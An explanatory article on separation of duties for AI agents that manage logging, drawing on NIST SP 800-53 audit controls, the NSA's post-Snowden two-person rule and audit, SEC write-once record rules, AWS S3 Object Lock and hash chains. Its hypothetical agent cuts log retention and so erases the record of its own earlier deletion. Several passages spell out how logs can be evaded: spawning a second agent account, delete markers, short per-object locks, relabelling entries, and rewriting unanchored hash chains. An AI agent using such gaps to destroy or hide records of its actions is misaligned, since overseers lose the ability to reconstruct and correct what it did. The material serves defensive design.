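# Separation of duties when AI agents administer their own logging infrastructure

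## The rules that keep operators away from their own records

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no single party can both complete it and hide it. Bookkeepers used it long before computers existed, by not letting the clerk who approves a payment also keep the ledger. In computing, it keeps the people who run a system away from the records of what they did to it. These records are logs, files to which software adds a dated line for each notable event, such as a login, a deleted file or a changed permission. Investigators work largely from logs after an accident or a theft, so an administrator who can edit them can remove the evidence.

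Companies have begun giving administrative work to AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands and calling software tools. Running servers, managing storage and configuring monitoring are related jobs, so it is convenient to give them all to one agent. The old separation of duties can then disappear without anyone deciding to end it.

### One agent and a full disk

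Suppose a company has an agent that restarts failed servers, keeps disks from filling up and configures the monitoring. On 3 March, while restarting a stuck database server, it runs a clean-up command in the wrong directory and deletes a customer's files. The server logs the command. The company keeps its logs for 90 days, so that log entry should last until 1 June.

On 12 April the disk that holds the logs is 95% full. The alert goes to the agent because it manages disk space, and the agent cuts the retention period from 90 days to 30. The storage software deletes all log entries from before 13 March, and the alert clears. A week later the customer asks where the files went, but the entry that would have shown this has been deleted.

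The agent may only have been freeing disk space, as the company deployed it to do. The log still records the retention change, but that entry would look the same if the agent had meant to hide its mistake. An instruction never to tamper with logs might not have helped, because trimming old logs is ordinary disk management.

### The life of a log record

Log administration means deciding what a system records, where the records go, how long they stay there and who may read or delete them. Different parties can hold these powers. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a good guide to them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes this catalogue of safeguards as Special Publication 800-53, and US federal agencies apply it to their systems. Its fifth revision, from 2020, has a family of controls on audit records, and most of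 those controls would apply to the line of 3 March.

A server logs only the kinds of event it is configured to log. NIST asks organizations to choose those kinds, justify the choice and revisit it. Its example is a system that could log every file access but normally does not, because of the load. Whoever chooses what to log can prevent a record from being created. If someone had asked the agent in February to speed up the database server, it might have turned off deletion logging for a good reason.

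A new log line sits on the server itself until a forwarding program copies it to a central store. Before that happens, anyone who controls the server can edit the line or stop the forwarder. NIST lets each organization decide how often to transfer its logs. If transfers are hourly, the party being recorded may hold the only copy of a line for up to an hour.

Power over the central store comes from setting the retention period and deciding what happens when space runs out. NIST requires an alert when logging fails, including when storage is full. An organization may also choose to overwrite the oldest records, shut the system down, or stop generating records. Only shutting the system down preserves the evidence, but it also stops the service. The agent's action on 12 April was close to the overwriting that NIST permits. The problem is that the agent chose this response itself, that day, when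 the records at risk included its own.

Someone also has to review the logs, and whoever is in charge of that decides how often to look, what counts as unusual and who is told about it. NIST asks that tools for summarizing logs not change the original content or time order of the records, but a party that configures the monitoring can still do damage without changing either. For example, if the agent's own account sets off forty false alarms a day, excluding that account from the alerts looks like a sensible fix, but it leaves the account's records intact with nobody reading them.

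Deletion comes last, and NIST's standard is that organizations keep audit records until they no longer need them for administrative, legal, audit or other operational purposes, which include subpoenas and law enforcement. Deleting a record properly therefore means judging that nobody will need it. When the agent changed a number, it made that judgement for sixty days' worth of records that the company had meant to keep.

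### Two keys

The computing literature on this problem goes back at least to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder listed design principles for secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One is separation of privilege: where feasible, a lock that needs two keys is more robust and flexible than a lock that needs one. If different parties hold the keys, a single accident, deception or breach of trust is not enough to open the lock. Saltzer and Schroeder allowed for the holders to be programs as well as people or organizations, so the principle can also apply to AI agents. Another principle, least privilege, gives every program and user only the access that the job requires.

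Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that these two ideas had become staples of security practice, while others on the list, such as simplicity and complete mediation (checking every access), had failed to thrive. This is slightly uncomfortable because requiring two keys does little to protect a record that can be reached without them.

Two-person control applies separation of privilege to a single action, which takes effect only after two authorized parties have each agreed to it. Privileged access management means issuing, limiting, recording and withdrawing the credentials that can change or destroy systems. Many organizations prefer just-in-time access, in which the issuer grants a privileged credential for one task and withdraws it when the task ends. Most also keep some form of break-glass access for emergencies, which skips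 normal approval and is followed by a review.

David Clark and David Wilson brought bookkeeping's version of separation of duties into computer security in 1987, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Military security had concentrated on secrecy, but they argued that businesses worry more about whether their data is correct and have two old ways of keeping it correct. The first is to let people change important data only through approved procedures, which Clark and Wilson called well-formed transactions. The second is to have different people carry out the different parts of an operation. When a business buys goods, for example, one person authorizes the order, another records the delivery, and another authorizes payment. An employee would then need an accomplice to pay for goods that never arrived.

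The Clark-Wilson model turns separation of duties into rules that a computer can enforce. The system keeps a list of who may run which procedure on which data, and someone has to certify that the list respects the separation of duties. A party that certifies a procedure may not run it. Every procedure must also log enough information for a later reader to reconstruct what happened, and the log must be append-only, meaning that new entries can be added but old ones can't be changed. In the full-disk example, the company's list would have contained an entry that let the agent run the retention-setting procedure on the log of its own actions. Under the model, someone other than the agent would have had to review and approve that entry.

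### Static and dynamic separation

Later writers distinguished static from dynamic separation. Static separation forbids one party from ever holding certain roles together, such as server operator and log administrator. Dynamic separation lets a party hold both roles but not use both on the same transaction. Most software teams use dynamic separation. Any engineer may propose or approve changes, but nobody may approve their own.

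Static separation is easy to check because an auditor can read the list of roles and look for forbidden pairs, but it requires enough parties to fill the separate roles, and a team of three may not have them. Dynamic separation suits small teams better, but the system must record who did what on each transaction and compare identities before allowing the next step. A party that can alter this record can defeat the rule. An agent that can start a second agent under a new account can defeat it without altering the record, because the system treats the two accounts as different parties.

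Static rules are also preferable for logs because dynamic rules apply to single transactions, while a retention setting affects the records of everything an operator has done over months. The retention change of 12 April destroyed the record of the 3 March deletion, but a dynamic rule would have treated the two as unrelated because they were separate transactions.

### What NIST requires

NIST's catalogue turns these ideas into numbered controls, with bracketed enhancements that an organization can add. The following apply most directly to operators and their records.

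| Control | Requirement | Parties named in the control or its guidance |
|---|---|---|
| AC-5, separation of duties | Document which duties need separating, and set access rights to match | "individuals"; the guidance adds "roles" |
| AC-3(2), dual authorization | Enforce two approvals for the privileged commands or other actions that the organization lists | "two authorized individuals" |
| AU-9, protection of audit information | Protect audit information and logging tools from unauthorized access, modification and deletion, and alert someone on detecting any | "personnel or roles" to receive the alert |
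| AU-9(2), separate storage | Keep audit records on a physically different system or component from the one under audit | none |
| AU-9(4), subset of privileged users | Let only a chosen subset manage the logging | "privileged users or roles" |
| AU-9(5), dual authorization | Enforce two approvals for moving or deleting the audit information that the organization lists | "two authorized individuals" |
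| AU-9(6), read-only access | Give a chosen subset permission to read audit information and no more | "privileged users or roles" |

Other enhancements of AU-9 call for write-once media and cryptographic protection of the records. NIST issued a minor release of the catalogue in August 2025, but the only existing control it lists as revised is not in the table.

AU-9 alone would have done nothing on 12 April. NIST counts log settings as audit information, so the control covers the retention period, but it guards only against *unauthorized* changes, and the company had authorized the agent to manage the disk. AU-9(4) would have done much more. NIST warns that someone with privileged access who is also the subject of an audit may inhibit the auditing or modify the records, so this control separates audit privileges from all others. The agent could still have restarted servers, but it could not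 have changed the retention period.

AU-9(5) covers the movement and deletion of audit information, which leaves a gap here because the agent only changed a setting and left the deleting to the storage software. A company that wanted two approvals for a retention cut would be wise to add that command to its list under AC-3(2). The two controls also differ on emergencies that need an immediate response to protect public or environmental safety, which would hardly include a full log disk at an ordinary company. Under AC-3(2), organizations should consider the risk of waiting for a second approval, while the guidance to AU-9(5) removes the requirement for one.

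The guidance to AC-5 states the principle most directly: security staff who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. Otherwise, a party that assigns roles could give itself the log administrator's role. NIST adds that violations can span systems, so an organization has to check them together. An agent with modest rights in the cloud console, the backup system and the monitoring tool may hold a forbidden combination of rights that a review of any one system would miss.

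The organization decides which commands, records and roles these controls cover, and AU-9(4) doesn't stop a company from naming its infrastructure agent as the chosen subset of privileged users. NIST groups controls into baselines, default sets that depend on how much harm a compromise would do. STIG Viewer's online index, *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, places AC-5 in the moderate and high baselines, and CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users* places AU-9(4) in the same two, so a low-impact system has neither control by default. SPARTA's *AU-9(5)*, a page in the Aerospace Corporation's catalogue of threats to spacecraft, goes much further, pairing the control with a rule that two authorized people be present for all access to and actions on systems that can command the craft.

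### Whether the wording covers an agent

NIST had employees in mind, but its definitions make AU-9(4) and AU-9(6) apply to an AI agent about as well as they apply to a person. NIST's glossary defines a user as an individual, or a process acting on an individual's behalf, with authority to access the system. It defines a subject as an individual, a process or a device. An AI agent runs as a process, so limits on users and subjects apply to it. An agent can also hold a role, because NIST describes role-based access in terms of the subject's role.

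"Individual" is a different matter. Both definitions list individuals and processes as separate things, which implies that a process is not an individual. On that reading AC-3(2) and AU-9(5) require two human beings, and an engineer plus an agent will not do, let alone two agents. This is an inference from drafting that predates the present generation of agents, and a company could argue with it. (Whether a second agent catches enough to deserve the job is an empirical question, and researchers have started to test it.)

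AC-5 is the worst fit because it requires organizations to document the duties of individuals. A company might document the duties of its server team and its audit team, keep the two groups of people separate, and still let both delegate their work to agents that share one service account. The company would appear to meet the requirement, though an auditor could object based on the word "roles" in the guidance.

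The phrase about acting on an individual's behalf is also hard to apply when an automatic alert starts an agent, because it is unclear who that individual is. Saltzer and Schroeder defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and hence as the unit of accountability. If the individual is always the head of infrastructure, then ten agents are ten processes working for one person. One of them approving another's request would be self-approval, which includes approval by the party that made the request or by another agent under the same control.

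NIST is working on control overlays that could settle some of this. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, a bulletin announcing the project, describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and guidance made by tailoring a baseline. An overlay can specify details that the baseline leaves open for a particular kind of system. The concept paper came out in August 2025 and proposed overlays for single agents and for systems of several agents. Both are still proposed use cases, according to the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, as updated on 20 October 2026. The project's new name follows an executive order of 29 September telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The page links to a draft outline for only one use case, predictive AI, dating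 from January 2026. For now a company has to decide for itself what "individual" means when the operator is an agent.

### Credentials, machinery and judgement

The wording matters less if one asks directly how independent the operator and the record are of each other. The three kinds of independence to look for are separate credentials, separate machinery and separate judgement. An arrangement can easily have one and lack the others.

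Credentials are separate when nothing the operator has or can obtain allows it to change the record. Giving the agent one account for servers and reserving another for logs achieves little if the agent administers a server that stores the log account's password, or if it can create accounts or assign roles. NIST's description of mandatory access control provides a useful standard, under which a subject that holds a privilege can neither pass it to another subject nor change the rules that govern access.

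Separate machinery means keeping the record in a different administrative domain, a set of systems with its own administrators and credentials. A log server in another building satisfies AU-9(2), but if one cloud account controls both that server and the operator's systems, an operator who cannot edit the log may still be able to delete the server. Shared software carries a similar risk, so NIST offers a further enhancement, AU-9(7), which puts audit information on a machine with a different operating system so that one vulnerability does not expose both machines.

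Separate judgement is the hardest to establish, because no list of permissions reveals it. It requires a reviewer who works from evidence the operator did not select and who would not make the operator's mistakes. When two checkers tend to miss the same things, their failures are correlated, and the second check adds less than an independent one would. NIST accepts automated reviewers in some places. Its guidance on chain of custody provides for an automated review function that is separate from the function that releases the information. Another enhancement, AU-6(8), calls for analysis of the full text of privileged commands, including parameters, on a physically distinct system. On 12 April, a sound review depended on those parameters. A reviewer who saw only the agent's note that it had cleared a disk alert would probably have approved, whether that reviewer was a second copy of the same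 model or an engineer with thirty other requests waiting. To refuse, the reviewer had to see the number 30 in the command and ask whether somebody might still want to know about events between 12 January and 13 March.

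## The NSA after Snowden: two-person control over system administrators

System administrators could hide harmful actions in routine work long before AI agents did any of that work. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a system administrator, gave journalists classified documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. The NSA responded by making administrators work in pairs and planning to automate most of their jobs. Auditors later checked some of these reforms, so the case is a useful human baseline for organizations that now give the same work to agents.

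### What Snowden could reach

Snowden, who worked in Hawaii for the NSA contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, did not need administrator rights to read most of what he took. Officials told NPR that the documents sat in a file-sharing area of the NSA's internal website, open to anyone with the right top-secret clearance (KPBS's *Officials*, 2013). In SBS's *Comment*, Shane Harris of *Foreign Policy* described an interview in which Lonny Anderson, the NSA's technology chief, said that this clearance accounted for "the lion's share" of the material. Administrator rights let Snowden read a little more and, more importantly, take files off the network, which Anderson said an ordinary user could not have done.

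Snowden's duties also helped hide his copying. Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, said in DVIDS's *Alexander*, a Defense Department news story, that Snowden ran a SharePoint (document-sharing) account, moved data as part of his job and had access to thumb drives. One of his tasks was to move sensitive documents to a safer location, where the NSA could tag them and track who read them. The NSA saw him moving documents, one official told NPR, "but it was his job." His supervisors did not realize he was also making copies.

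An administrator could also influence the record. When a congressman asked on 18 June 2013 what a system administrator does, Alexander's answer included setting "the auditing and stuff" on part of the network (House Intelligence Committee transcript, *House Select Intelligence Committee Holds Hearing on Disclosure of National Security Agency*, 2013). The people who did the server work therefore also did some of the log administration. Alexander was describing the job in general and did not say which audit settings Snowden controlled.

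The NSA already used two-person control for searches of its data. Chris Inglis, its deputy director, told the same hearing that a second person oversaw analysts' queries. A search of the bulk phone records needed approval from one of 20 specially trained analysts or their two managers. These checks did not cover administrators, who could move data from one machine to another alone.

### What the logs could show

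Officials gave conflicting accounts of how much the logs could show about what Snowden took. In August 2013, unnamed officials told the Associated Press that he had deleted or bypassed logs of what he viewed and downloaded (published by CBS News as *Edward Snowden's digital maneuvers still stumping U.S. government*). NSA spokeswoman Vanee Vines would not say whether he had found a way to download files without the agency knowing. A month later, Anderson told NPR that the NSA had "an extremely good idea" of what data Snowden got access to. In December, an unnamed senior official told the *New York Times* that investigators still did not know everything he had taken (reported by GBH, 2013).

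Anderson and the December official may both have been right, because Anderson was talking about access and the official was talking about what Snowden took. A log can show that an account opened a file without showing that a copy left the building. In August 2016 the Defense Department's Inspector General put the total at about 1.5 million documents, and the House Intelligence Committee (2016) published the same estimate that December. The claim that Snowden deleted logs has weaker support because it came from anonymous officials.

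If Snowden did delete the logs, copies on a system he could not reach would have preserved the evidence. But the *Times* also reported two problems that safer log storage would not have solved. Snowden had reportedly used other employees' credentials, in which case even complete logs would have attributed his actions to the wrong people. His site also lacked a system to warn supervisors that he was opening large numbers of classified files. Anderson similarly conceded on the record that the NSA's controls were not designed to alert anyone when an administrator removed documents.

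### Two administrators at a time

At the June hearing, Alexander called a two-person rule for administrators a work in progress. The following Sunday, he announced in a television interview that the NSA would adopt one. According to a press report quoted in Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013), the rule would add a second check on each attempt to access sensitive information and would limit each of the agency's roughly 1,000 system administrators.

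By July, Alexander said the rule was already in force. Kimberly Dozier of the Associated Press reported in *NSA enacts anti-leak measures* that an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present, and that server rooms were now locked and required a team of two to enter. Ashton Carter, the deputy defense secretary, said the rule applied wherever administrators had "elevated" clearance to read sensitive information, according to Fox News. In September, Anderson added that the NSA had restricted thumb drives and other ways of storing data to two-person control areas. CIO described a narrower rule, which required two people with similar roles and authority to act together on specific functions, such as storing or backing up data.

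These versions would stop different things. A rule about server rooms would not stop an administrator from copying files over the network from a desk. A rule about removable media would have been more relevant to Snowden, because taking the files out was the step that required his special rights. It is less clear whether any version covered changes to audit settings. Pairing administrators with similar authority means the second can understand what the first is doing, but if both can change the logs, they could still agree to remove the evidence. Preventing that requires a third person to administer the logs.

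The rule was hard to apply everywhere. Alexander said that the NSA had some 15,000 sites to fix, and that some small ones had only one system administrator. Such a site would need a second employee or a remote approver, unless the agency moved its systems elsewhere. Even if the NSA had applied the rule at 99% of the sites, administrators could still have worked alone at the other 150. Those gaps would matter more for theft than for carelessness, because a thief could look for them.

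In *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2013) recalled that the US Navy adopted two-man control for encryption keys after John Walker, a chief warrant officer, sold some to the Soviet Union. Schneier called the measure effective but expensive, and in *Protecting Against Leakers* he estimated that two-person control can double personnel costs. The Navy's task was probably easier, because encryption keys are a defined set of items that an organization can lock up and count. Administrators issue commands all day, most of them harmless, so someone has to decide which commands require a second person.

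### Replacing the administrators

On 8 August 2013 Alexander told a cybersecurity conference in New York that the NSA was cutting its system administrators by about 90%. Nextgov's *NSA Will Replace Potential Snowdens With Computers* (2013) reports him saying that people had been transferring data and securing networks, work that machines were "probably better" at. He put the number of administrators at about 1,000, so roughly 100 would remain.

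The Washington Times (2013) reported that the cuts would come over several years as the agency moved to a cloud system, in which software manages a shared pool of servers. The plan was older than the leaks, but Vines acknowledged that the NSA had sped it up afterwards, according to TechWell's *NSA Automating Systems Administrator Jobs after Security Leak* (2013), and Alexander expected the result to be faster and "more defensible and more secure."

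The plan had reasonable arguments in its favor. A smaller group has fewer potential leakers, and pairing 100 administrators costs less than pairing 1,000. Moving the work to a central system might also have removed some of the sites with a single administrator. Schneier (2013) scornfully objected in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins* that computerized systems still need trusted people to run them. He was kinder in *Protecting Against Leakers*, where he wrote that the best defense is to need fewer trusted people and that Alexander was doing this, though too late. Alan Kessler, head of the data security company Vormetric, told Dark Reading in *NSA Cuts 90% Of System Admin Jobs* (2013) that the number of administrators mattered less than what each could do, "because it only takes one," and that it would be better to keep administrators from reading sensitive data at all.

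If a program took over Snowden's task of moving sensitive documents to a safer location, much of his authority would pass to whoever controls the program. The program would need much of the access he had, because it would have to open each document in the old location and write it to the new one. No employee would handle the files, but somebody would still write the program's instructions, hold its credentials and decide what it logs. If that person added a second destination, the program would make an extra copy of every document it moved, perhaps at every site. The logs would show the program's account moving documents, as it is supposed to do.

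Two-person control therefore has to cover changes to the program's instructions. Watching the remaining administrators enter a server room achieves little if one of them can make those changes alone. The automation Alexander had in mind in 2013 would mostly have carried out steps that engineers had fixed in advance. An AI agent chooses many of its own steps, so it takes over part of the administrator's judgement as well as the access. That means the company has to control the agent as well as the people who configure it.

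### The Inspector General's audit

The two-person rule was part of "Secure the Net", a set of reforms that the NSA began in June 2013 and that grew to 40 initiatives. Two years later, the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of them. Congress wanted an independent check, which led to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The report was secret until June 2017, when the government released a redacted version in response to a freedom-of-information request (Government Executive, 2017).

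The auditors worked from January to July 2016. They chose seven initiatives that they considered higher risk and visited four sites: the NSA's headquarters, its Texas and Utah centers, and a laboratory at North Carolina State University. They did not select the sites as a statistical sample, so their results are not a rate for the whole agency. The Department of Defense Inspector General reached these findings:

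| Initiative | Finding |
|---|---|
| New model for system administration | In place, with tiers of access based on assigned tasks |
| Count of system administrators | In place; the NSA also withdrew privileged access from users who did not need it |
| Two-person access to data centers and machine rooms | Partial; some server racks stood unlocked, and there was no guidance on managing keys |
| Two-stage authentication, which requires a second proof of identity | Partial; it did not extend to all high-risk users |
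| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effective; it did not cover all privileged activity |
| Fewer privileged users | No reduction |
| Fewer data transfer agents, the staff allowed to use removable media | No reduction; the number rose over the following year |

The two-person initiative that the auditors examined controlled access to rooms. At the Texas, Utah and North Carolina sites, they found unlocked server racks inside those rooms, so even if two people had to enter together, one could then reach the equipment alone. The control would not have applied to an administrator who logged in over the network. Redactions hide most details of the other 33 initiatives, and the NSA may also have required two people for some commands. Still, the audit supports a much smaller claim than Anderson's 2013 promise that privileged users were "not going to do anything alone."

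The shortfall in two-stage authentication matters because Snowden reportedly borrowed credentials. A stolen password is less useful when administrators must also give a second proof of identity, and the log is then better evidence of who acted. The monitoring gap affected review because some privileged activity fell outside the technology meant to oversee it.

The NSA also had poor records of who held these powers. It marked the reduction in privileged users as complete in July 2013, but officials could not document how many there had been before or after. They had worked from a manually kept spreadsheet that they no longer had. The agency had withdrawn privileged access from some users and made them reapply, then treated the resulting count as a reduction instead of a starting point. The auditors found that the number rose steadily once enrolment began. In late 2013 Anderson had claimed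 a 30% cut in privileged access, which is hard to credit without a reliable starting figure. (The audit did not test Alexander's 90% plan directly, since privileged users include network administrators and others.)

The NSA also kept its list of data transfer agents manually, and the list became corrupted in the months before the leaks came to light. In early 2014 the NSA made all the agents reapply, compared the number of requests with an earlier estimate that it could not support, and declared the reduction complete. Poor lists weaken two-person control because guards and software can't require two authorized people without a reliable record of who is authorized.

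Gregory Smithberger, the NSA's chief information officer, agreed with all the recommendations and called the agency's progress "a good news story." He defended its haste as a response to an urgent threat and said it had not been feasible to finish every initiative by the director's deadline of June 2015. He also argued that no set of measures could remove all insider risk. The auditors agreed but replied that the NSA had still not effectively carried out three of the seven initiatives. In its *Snowden report highlights*, the House Intelligence Committee also expressed concern that the NSA had not done enough to reduce the risk of another massive disclosure.

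Smithberger agreed with the recommendations, but his strategy for two-stage authentication did not include all system and network administrators, and he did not commit to automated monitoring of everyone with privileged access. The auditors asked him for further comments by 27 September 2016.

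## Financial records and cloud logs that their owner cannot rewrite

The NSA's reforms mostly tried to limit what administrators could do. Another approach lets administrators run the everyday systems but keeps the records outside their control. US brokerage firms have been subject to such a rule since 1997, and cloud companies now sell storage that can satisfy it.

### What brokers may not erase

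The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep a daily record of every purchase, sale and movement of cash. A firm that had cheated its customers would have a reason to edit that record.

The SEC's Rule 17a-4(f) allowed electronic records only in a "non-rewriteable, non-erasable format". This write-once storage, known in the industry as WORM ("write once, read many"), prevents anyone from changing or deleting a record until its retention period ends.

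When the SEC (2022) amended the rule, it noted that it had drafted the 1997 version with optical disks such as CD-ROMs in mind. Nobody could rewrite such a disk, whatever their rank or password. In 2003 the SEC also accepted storage that used hardware and software together to prevent overwriting, and in 2019 it accepted software alone. Firms could then use ordinary disks, but the protection depended on who administered the software.

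Other provisions cover faults that locking records does not prevent. The system must automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately, so that an incomplete record does not become the permanent version. A firm that uses WORM must also be able to account for how records got into the system. The provisions also require a backup, or something equally reliable, in case the system itself is lost.

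### Getting the records out

A regulator also needs a way to obtain the records if the firm collapses or refuses to cooperate. Before the 2022 amendments, a firm that kept records only in electronic form had to engage at least one third party that could access and download them. The SEC describes this party's job as giving regulators the records if the firm "fails or is unable to do so".

Under the rule, the third party could read the records but had no power to stop a deletion. Its access was useful because the firm could gain little by stalling. NCC Group, a security company, told the SEC that this gave firms a clear incentive to cooperate from the outset. Critics answered that it also exposed firms to leaks and attacks by giving an outsider access to client information.

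The SEC proposed replacing the third party with a senior officer of the firm, but after objections it let firms choose between the two. The officer, called a designated executive officer, must belong to senior management and be able to provide the records personally or through one of up to three named specialists. The officer may also appoint two deputies but remains responsible whatever they do.

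This removes the outsider's access and some of the independence. An executive who has promised to hand over records still works for the firm, and a specialist may be the administrator who runs the record system. An AI agent could not be a specialist because the rule requires an employee, but it does not stop that employee from asking an agent to fetch the records.

Cloud companies told the SEC that they could not sign the usual undertaking to produce records, because they own the disks but the broker controls the record system. They may now promise instead not to obstruct regulators and to help them reach the records. This option is open only if the broker can reach the records without the cloud company's help, such as having the company decrypt them first.

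### An audit trail instead of a lock

The 2022 amendments also gave firms an alternative to WORM. Brokers had complained that WORM systems were expensive, hard to search and useful only for compliance. They ran their businesses on live systems, copied snapshots into WORM and answered most requests from regulators using the live systems. SEC staff typically accepted this and would ask for the WORM copy only if they suspected the records had been altered. The copy matters most in those cases, but they are rare, and firms had to maintain a lot of storage for them.

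A firm may now store its required records on the live system if that system keeps a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, with enough information to re-create the original. The trail covers only the final records that the rules require, so a broker need not preserve every version of a trading record that updates throughout the day.

Some trade groups wanted the SEC to require only "appropriate systems and controls", as the Commodity Futures Trading Commission does for the firms it regulates. The SEC refused because it wanted a testable outcome. An examiner can pick a changed record and ask the firm to produce the original.

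The SEC designed the audit trail to protect records as well as WORM does, but WORM prevents changes and an audit trail only records them, so the trail itself needs protection. The rule calls for enough security to ensure that records are authentic, but it does not require that someone other than the system's administrator control the trail. A firm could pass the examiner's test with a system whose administrator can edit both a record and its trail.

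The rule also has a gap when software makes a change. The SEC first proposed that the audit trail include the identity of the individual behind every change. National Regulatory Services, a compliance consultancy, pointed out that an automated process often makes the change. The final rule requires the date and time of every action, automated or not, but the individual's identity only "if applicable". If an agent altered a trade record, the trail would have to include the change and its time, but the wording does not plainly require the agent's identity. If the agent was using an employee's account, the trail might list the employee.

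### Two kinds of lock in the cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers a software version of WORM called S3 Object Lock. Its S3 storage service keeps files as "objects" in containers called buckets and can hold several versions of each object. Object Lock protects a version from deletion or overwriting until a set date. According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, Cohasset Associates has assessed it for use by firms subject to Rule 17a-4. Customers choose between two modes:

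| | Governance mode | Compliance mode |
|---|---|---|
| Who can delete a locked version early | Users with a special bypass permission | Nobody, including the account's root user |
| Who can shorten the retention period | Users with the same permission | Nobody |
| Who can lengthen it | Users with permission to set retention | Users with permission to set retention |
| Other ways to destroy the record early | Delete the whole AWS account | Delete the whole AWS account |

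Governance mode protects logs from an agent only if the agent lacks the bypass permission and cannot grant it to itself. An agent with every S3 permission has this one too. A request to delete a locked version must also include an instruction to bypass the lock, but AWS's web console adds it by default, so a user with the permission could delete the version there without noticing the lock.

Compliance mode would have saved the evidence in the full-disk example, in which an agent cut log retention from 90 days to 30. When a bucket has a default retention period, S3 sets a separate expiry date for each object version when it arrives. The log entry of 3 March would have been protected until 1 June, and the agent's change on 12 April could have affected only entries that arrived after it.

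The main argument against compliance mode is that nobody can correct a mistake. If someone types 9,000 days instead of 90, the company has to store the logs for almost 25 years or delete the account. If a program writes customers' passwords into a log, the passwords stay there until the lock expires. AWS suggests testing retention settings in governance mode first.

Even in compliance mode, an agent can make a record hard to find. Object Lock protects a particular version, so the agent can still upload a new version under the same name or send a delete request that does not specify a version. S3 answers that delete request with a success response and adds a delete marker, which hides the locked version without removing it. A monitoring tool that reads only current versions would find a substitute or nothing, so reviewers need to check older versions too.

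Whoever writes the logs may also be able to weaken the lock. A retention period set on an individual object overrides the bucket's default, so an agent with permission to set this period could lock its own logs for only a day. The company can prevent this with a bucket policy that sets a minimum. S3 also offers legal holds, which have no expiry date, but anyone with the relevant permission can remove them.

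### A separate account for the logs

Deleting the AWS account deletes the logs even in compliance mode, so it matters which account holds them. If the logs share an account with the company's servers, deleting it would also destroy the servers, which few people would do to hide a mistake, though an attacker might. But sharing an account also makes it easy for an agent that runs the servers to gain control over the log settings.

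Many companies therefore use a log archive account, a separate cloud account that holds only logs and has its own administrators. Other accounts can send logs to it but cannot change or delete them once they are stored. An agent with full control of the server account could create new users and roles in that account, but they could do nothing in the archive unless the archive's settings allowed it.

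Keeping the log archive in a separate AWS account puts it in a different administrative domain, but deleting it would not interrupt any service, which makes deletion more tempting. Companies often group their AWS accounts under a management account whose administrators can close the others. A separate archive account does not protect the logs from an infrastructure agent that has those administrators' powers or runs the login system that the archive's administrators use.

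A separate archive also takes staff time, because someone outside the server team has to administer it. Engineers still need to read logs when they investigate faults, so the company can give them read-only access or keep a short-lived second copy in the server account.

### AWS's advice on agent logs

In *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, part of its guidance for companies that build AI agents, AWS recommends compliance mode for agents' most important logs. It says each entry should include the time, the agent's ID, the type of operation, the reason for the decision and the outcome. The agent's ID would fill the gap in the SEC's wording. The stated reason is weaker evidence if it comes from the agent itself. AWS also points to CloudTrail, its service for recording requests to its cloud systems. A reviewer can compare those records with the agent's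 explanation.

AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. Keeping some logs for less time saves money, but whoever sorts the entries also decides how long each one is kept. If an agent classed its own retention changes as debugging information, the record of them could expire within two weeks without anyone bypassing a lock. AWS does not specify in this guidance who should sort the entries or administer the logs, so a company could follow every step and still give both jobs to the agent.

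The guidance also tells companies to remove personal data before logs reach storage. This is especially important in compliance mode, where nobody can remove the data later.

### A chain of three entries

A company can also make a log tamper-evident, so that someone can detect a change even if the storage did not prevent it. One common method is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and the same text always produces the same fingerprint. A hash chain computes each fingerprint from the current entry and the previous fingerprint.

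Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but simple arithmetic can show how the chain works. In this example, we calculate each new fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the number in the new entry and keeping the last two digits. For the first entry, the previous fingerprint is 0.

| Log entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Agent restarts server 14 | 0 × 7 + 14 = 14 | 14 |
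| Agent deletes 230 files | 14 × 7 + 230 = 328 | 28 |
| Agent sets retention to 30 days | 28 × 7 + 30 = 226 | 26 |

If someone changes "230 files" to "3 files", anyone who checks the log will get 14 × 7 + 3 = 101, which gives a fingerprint of 01 instead of the recorded 28. Removing the entry would also leave a mismatch, because the retention entry would then produce 28 instead of 26.

This arithmetic is too weak for real use because changing 230 to 30, for example, would leave the fingerprint at 28. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same fingerprint.

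An administrator who controls the whole log does not need to find one. After changing 230 to 3, the administrator can replace 28 with 01 and recalculate the final fingerprint as 37. The fingerprints 14, 01 and 37 form a consistent chain, so anyone who checks only the log will find nothing wrong. The administrator could also delete the retention entry, and the two remaining entries would still form a valid chain.

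An external checkpoint can expose both changes. Suppose that after the retention entry, the company had told an outside auditor that the log had three entries and a final fingerprint of 26. The rewritten log has a final fingerprint of 37 and the shortened log has only two entries, so neither matches. The auditor needs to store only two numbers, but has to keep them where the administrator cannot change them.

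A checkpoint protects only the entries made before it. If the company sends one each midnight, an administrator can rewrite the day's entries until then. The auditor also cannot recover the original text from a checkpoint, so they would know that someone had changed the log, but not that the agent had deleted 230 files. To recover the text, the company needs a copy that the administrator cannot alter, such as one in a locked archive.

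Normal expiry makes a log chain harder to check, because the surviving chain starts partway through whether the oldest entries expired on schedule or because an agent cut the retention period. The auditor therefore needs a record of how long the company meant to keep entries.

### What never reaches the archive

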